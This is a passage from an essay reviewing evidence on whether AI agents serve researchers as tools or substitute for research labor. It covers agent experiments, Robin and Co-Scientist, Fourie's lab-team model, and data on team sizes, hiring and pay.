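| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Kirgis and colleagues also found agents strong in execution and weaker in ideas, but here the gap in ideas is small. AI judges may not measure that gap well. The reviewing program that comes with The AI Scientist agreed with past conference decisions about two-thirds of the time, on a measure where guessing scores half. AI judges may also favour the way AI writes, which would help explain the large lead in rigour. The same caution applies to Fujimura's reviewers.

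Almost 1,000 agents produced 936 papers in 12 weeks, a rate that few human groups could match. But the people involved set the general directions, paid for the computing and set the budgets. They also observed that agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. On the removal test, the community of agents kept going for three months and policed itself to some extent, but people still had to sort through the output to decide which results deserved attention and whether any were important.

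### Agents that follow rules written by people

Agents need the least help when people have settled the question and the method in advance. *LoopTitan* (2026), a project on the design of language models, recorded almost everything its agents did. Researchers posed the questions and wrote or approved a specification for each study, covering which models to compare, what to keep constant, what would count as an answer, and how much chip time to use. Agents wrote the code, reviewed changes and ran the experiments, and researchers made decisions at four fixed points. The record covers 12 studies and 482 runs over 36 days. Of those runs, 31 failed or had to be stopped.

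If each study passed all four decision points once, people made 48 scheduled decisions, or about one for every ten runs. A team could not launch 13 runs a day for long if it had to write each one by hand. Writing the specifications probably took the most effort, because they contained most of the scientific judgment, but the record does not include the hours spent on them.

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents reproduced published finance studies and then recalculated the results under alternative choices of method, in what is called a multiverse analysis. In 324 runs, the researchers had to make at most ten decisions that the rules did not cover. Five of these were to try again to reproduce a study, and three of those attempts succeeded.

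The agents still needed looking after. The researchers wrote notes in the logs of 99 runs, and 91 runs had at least one stage that stopped and had to restart. Most of these stops were caused by crashes, usage limits or sessions that ended, interruptions that better software should reduce. In 35 runs, the researchers threw out some of the output because of a process failure. Two of those failures happened because the agents replied to a message instead of doing the work it described.

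A university would normally give this job to research assistants, who also need rules and notes and sometimes have to start over. Because people decide fewer than one case in thirty, the system adds labor in the ordinary sense, for work where the right procedure is known and the results can be checked against published ones.

### Medicine and materials

In biology, people still do the physical work. Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory. A 2026 paper in Nature describes its search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease. Robin read the literature, proposed that helping retinal cells clear debris might slow the disease, and suggested drugs to test. Researchers tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed further experiments. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan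 already prescribe for glaucoma. The drug is a promising lead, but tests on cells do not show that it helps patients.

Google's Co-Scientist, the subject of another 2026 Nature paper, starts with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a kind of tournament. Scientists then choose which to test and run the experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that experiments supported Co-Scientist's proposals in three areas of biomedicine, but that experiments have confirmed few AI discoveries of any kind.

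In one of these areas, Co-Scientist explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation but not published it. This resembles a shadow evaluation with a much better result. One difference is that the scientists who wrote the prompt already knew the answer, and what they chose to include could have pointed the system toward it.

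Both systems took over reading and proposing from people, and Robin also took over analysis. With the same laboratory staff, a thousand copies of Robin would list more drugs, but the laboratory would run no more experiments. The copies would help only by choosing better candidates, so by the fixed-hours test Robin is a tool for the laboratory, even though it does most of the thinking that a junior scientist would do.

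A 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents after they got an AI tool. This would have been nearly ideal evidence for the fixed-hours test, but it should not count as evidence at all. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research and asked for the paper's removal, and the preprint server withdrew it. Many people still cite the 44 percent figure. The withdrawal does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

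### Which results fit a tool and which fit labor

The table sorts the main results by the work people still did. "Labor" means that agents, with little supervision, did work a laboratory would otherwise have given to a person.

| Result | What people still did | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | Nearly everything, and AI slowed them down | Tool |
| Anthropic's coding sessions | Most decisions about what to do | Tool |
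| Anthropic's automation index | Supervised 26 percent of the work and directed most of the rest | Both |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | Chose the tasks and intervened in over half of the successes | Both |
| Engineering in the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues | Fixed one bug | Labor |
| Research judgment in the same evaluations | Supplied the question and would have had to redo the study | Tool |
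| Finance studies rerun by agents | Wrote the rules and decided about ten cases in 324 runs | Labor |
| The 12-week alphaXiv experiment | Set directions and budgets, and sorted the results | Both |
| Robin and Co-Scientist | Chose the goal and ran the experiments | Both |

Both labor entries involve work with a known procedure. They come from independent researchers with no AI system to sell, which makes them more persuasive than the company figures, although they cover a narrower range of tasks. They also suggest that AI has already increased the number of people who can run and analyse experiments on a computer. The number who can tell which experiments are worth running has grown much less, if at all.

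## What is happening to demand for human researchers

If agents can already do work that a laboratory would have given to an assistant, laboratories should be changing whom they hire. The three positions predict different results on this pay and hiring test. If AI is a tool, each researcher gets more done, so employers should want more researchers and pay them more. If AI is research labor, pay for the work it can do should fall toward the cost of running it, and employers should stop hiring people for that work. Under the task model, both could happen at once in different roles. For example, employers might hire fewer research programmers while professors' pay rises. We therefore can't learn much from the total number of research jobs unless we know which jobs they are.

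Agrawal and colleagues, who treat AI as a tool, think it can also change who is able to do a task. In the social sciences, people without special training are becoming able to do data analysis. Specialists in data analysis could then lose pay even if no machine replaced them, because more of their colleagues could do the work. In theoretical physics, by contrast, AI may mostly help the few experts who can judge its suggestions.

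### A team that grows before it shrinks

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, combines the opposing predictions in a model of one laboratory. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads it, sets the direction and judges the results. The other members do the "execution", which means running experiments, writing code and collecting data. The laboratory's output is

output = J^(1−w) × X^w

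where J is the leader's judgment, X is the amount of execution and w is its weight. AI does a share s of the execution tasks, at a fraction r of what a person costs. This makes execution cheaper, so the laboratory does more of it, but people do a smaller share of the work. If execution by people alone costs 1 per unit, then

cost per unit: c = 1 − s × (1 − r)

people employed besides the leader ∝ (1 − s) × c^(−1/(1−w))

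Fourie proves that the size of the team has at most one peak as AI improves. If there is a peak, it comes when

s = (w − r) / (w × (1 − r))

With w at 0.6 and r at 0.1, the team is largest when AI does about 93 percent of the execution. The table shows the path as multiples of the starting values. The last column is for a laboratory with the same costs but a fixed budget for execution.

| Share of execution AI does | Amount of execution | People employed besides the leader | People employed with a fixed budget |
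|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 percent | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.91 |
| 75 percent | 17 | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| 90 percent | 64 | 6.4 | 0.53 |
| 93 percent | 93 | 6.5 | 0.43 |
| 99 percent | 255 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 100 percent | 316 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, a laboratory whose AI does 99 percent of the execution still employs two and a half times as many people as it did before AI. Nearly all the job losses come at the very end, so growing teams would not assure a student choosing a career that the jobs will last. But this holds only if the laboratory can pay for 100 or 200 times as much execution whenever that is worthwhile. A university laboratory with a fixed grant is closer to the last column, where the number of people falls from the start.

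In the model, the team grows to a limit and never shrinks if people must always do more than about 7 percent of the execution, as they might in fields that require physical work. Fourie therefore expects the first peaks in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, where research involves no physical work.

#### The forecast

To estimate when the peak will occur, Fourie assumes that AI's coverage of research tasks is a/(a + h), where a is METR's time horizon and h is the length of a typical task. If a typical task takes eight hours, coverage is 67 percent at a horizon of 16 hours and 93 percent at about 100 hours. In simulations with a range of values, the median date of the peak is early 2027, or mid-2028 with a delay for adoption. If adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent, the peak occurs in only half of the simulations.

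I would not rely on these dates. METR's time horizon requires success on only half of the attempts, and a laboratory can't replace an assistant with a machine that fails half the time. Co-authors in pure mathematics are also usually colleagues of similar standing, so the model's division into a leader and assistants fits that field less well than it fits a biology laboratory.

So far the data neither support nor contradict the model. Fourie followed 2,279 principal investigators through 36,186 preprints and tested whether the number of authors had grown faster in computational research than in physical research as AI improved. Through December 2025 there was no detectable difference. Fourie's explanation is that coding agents arrived too late to affect the results. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026, 20 percent used such agents regularly, and most of the growth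 in use had come since the end of December 2025. The explanation is reasonable, but a decisive test of the model needs publication records through 2029.

### Team sizes among researchers who use AI

Fourie's model starts from evidence that AI goes with larger teams. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including those it rejected. Projects that planned to use AI had larger teams, covered a broader set of tasks and shifted more of their budgets toward people. Their scientific results were only modestly better, with most of the gain among the most successful projects. AI looks like a complement to staff here, since the applicants who planned to use it also wanted more people.

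Including rejected proposals helps rule out the possibility that the pattern only reflects what the agency likes to fund. But applicants still choose which projects use AI, and an ambitious project may need both AI and many people. A biology group that adds machine learning may also have to add someone who understands it. Proposals show planned staffing, and applicants have a reason to ask for more staff than they expect to get.

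*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Papers that used AI had 19 percent fewer authors than papers that did not, and most of the reduction was in junior scientists, defined as people who had not yet led a project.

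| Average number per paper | Papers without AI | Papers with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31 percent |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11 percent |

The number of authors on a paper is a poor measure of employment. In the table, scientists who used AI had two-thirds as many juniors on each paper, which by itself suggests that AI substitutes for juniors. But they also published about three times as many papers, which comes to about twice as many junior places per scientist. The same student may fill several of those places, so this doesn't show that AI users hire more people.

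The junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. They were also more likely to become leaders, although the statistical support for this is weak. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, they still found higher output among AI users, so the gap is less likely to come only from which scientists chose to use AI. But drive, good supervisors and access to data could still explain part of it, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully identify the cause. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, reads the career gains as a sign that AI helps scientists succeed in a system that rewards them for the number of papers they publish.

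The narrowing of research topics could affect jobs too. Hao and colleagues found that it was linked much more to where data were plentiful than to funding priorities. If AI raises demand for researchers, it may do so mainly in fields that already have large datasets. Most of these papers were written before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a model on scientific data. Researchers needed people to build those models, whereas a chatbot can write the code itself.

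#### After ChatGPT

Studies of the years since ChatGPT find small changes. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses statements of what each author did in 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team credited with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share credited with developing the idea and methods fell by 2.6 points. For teams of ten, the 2.6-point drop means about one fewer person credited with the idea and methods in every four papers. Average team size fell from 6.62 in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025.

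The change came almost entirely from new teams. Teams whose members had published together before divided their work much as they always had, and their average size rose from 4.19 to 4.85. Bianchini and Coroama had expected something like this, because an established team must renegotiate who does what, while a new team can plan around AI from the start. If they are right, hiring will also change slowly, as projects end and new ones begin.

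These results are compatible with Fourie's null result, because a shift that affected computational and physical fields equally would show up in a comparison of years but not in a comparison of fields. However, a comparison of years has no control group without access to ChatGPT, so the pandemic's aftermath or a change in who publishes in PLOS ONE could explain part of the difference between years.

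*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared papers by how much of their text appeared to be AI-modified. Papers with more signs of AI had authors who had been publishing for fewer years on average. They also had smaller teams, though the evidence for this was weaker in Nature's journals. Younger teams seem inconsistent with the idea that AI pushes juniors out, but younger researchers may be quicker to use AI for writing, and the detection method can mistake professional editing or a non-native speaker's style for AI.

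### Hiring and pay

Evidence about actual hiring is mostly anecdotal. *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* (Nature, February 2026) draws on interviews with more than four dozen researchers who use AI. Many said AI was already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis, work that often goes to graduate students and postdocs. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said some basic roles in computer modelling were already becoming obsolete.

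刘 (2026) gives further details of the interviews in *AI浪潮下,哪些科研岗位会受到冲击*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. A computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison said she would certainly have hired a research programmer for her new laboratory five years earlier, but now she might not need one. Nanshu Lu, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, had become more cautious about hiring graduate assistants and postdocs, partly because AI could share the work and partly because her funding was uncertain. Most interviewees thought bench scientists and senior project leaders were safer for now.

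These accounts fit the task model well, since the jobs under threat are the ones whose main tasks AI can do. They also fit the tests of agents, in which the agents were strong at engineering and weak at judgment. But the interviewees all used AI, and none of them could say how many positions had disappeared across science. Almost the only figure for jobs in the Chinese account is a 26 percent fall in membership of the American Translators Association's science and technology division in less than two and a half years.

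Yossi Matias, the head of research at Google, predicts the opposite for scientists. "We're going to need many more researchers," he said, according to Science Times (2026). He works for a company that sells AI to researchers, and his prediction includes no number or date. Still, he and the people Nature interviewed could both be right. A laboratory can stop hiring programmers but need more people to run the experiments its programs suggest.

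Structural biology gives his view some support. AlphaFold2 made job losses likely among the people who determine protein structures by experiment. Yet Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* reports that the number of papers using the slow experimental methods has not declined since. This is better evidence than an interview because it covers a whole field for several years after a large shock. However, a field can publish as many papers as before with fewer people.

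Pay for top researchers has risen enormously. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Fourie's model predicts gains for leaders, because cheaper execution makes their judgment more valuable. With the values in the table, a leader's earnings after paying for execution rise about 2.5-fold when AI does half of the tasks. But one reported offer is weak evidence about researchers' pay in general. It may also reflect competition between a few rich companies for people who know how to build the largest models, which could happen whether or not AI does any research.

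Job postings for research assistants, postdocs and staff at AI companies, sorted by role and field, would be more useful than any of this, but good public data is hard to find.

### Other reasons for hiring to change

Even with good figures, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI on staffing from the effect of funding. In the fixed-budget column of the table, AI that does half of the execution reduces the staff by 9 percent. A laboratory that lost 9 percent of its grant and used no AI would cut its staff by the same amount. Grants limit how many people universities can employ, and Requarth puts the success rate for applications to the UK's main research funder at around 19 percent. A funder could separate the two effects by giving AI budgets to a random selection of the laboratories it supports and comparing their hiring with that of the others over the next few years.

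Employers also act on what they expect AI to do. Technology companies are betting that it will replace many entry-level and some mid-level engineers, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. If a company stops hiring graduates because it expects AI to replace them, its hiring figures will look the same as those of a company whose agents already do the work, at least until it finds that it still needs graduates.

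Workers' expectations can distort the evidence in the other direction. If students avoid computational research because they think AI will take the jobs, employers will compete for the few who remain and pay them more, which would make AI look like a complement to researchers. Similarly, a university that cannot fill a postdoc position because the best candidate joined an AI company will employ fewer people, even though it wanted to hire more.

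Timing is the hardest problem, because AI that complements researchers today can replace them later. The US Army was still hiring human computers after ENIAC's debut, and in Fourie's model, teams grow until AI does most of the execution. Hiring could therefore rise whether AI will remain a tool or is still developing into a researcher. The economist Anton Korinek told Nature that AI would start to affect mathematicians' jobs in 2027, though mathematicians dispute this.

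Fewer junior jobs could also reduce the later supply of senior scientists. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, warned that laboratories now get more output for less money but may be breaking the path by which people become scientists. Juniors have typically taken seven to nine years to lead a project, so the full effect of hiring fewer of them in 2026 would not appear until the mid-2030s. Experienced leaders might then be scarce and very well paid, which would look like evidence that AI complements researchers even if the shortage began when AI replaced junior researchers.
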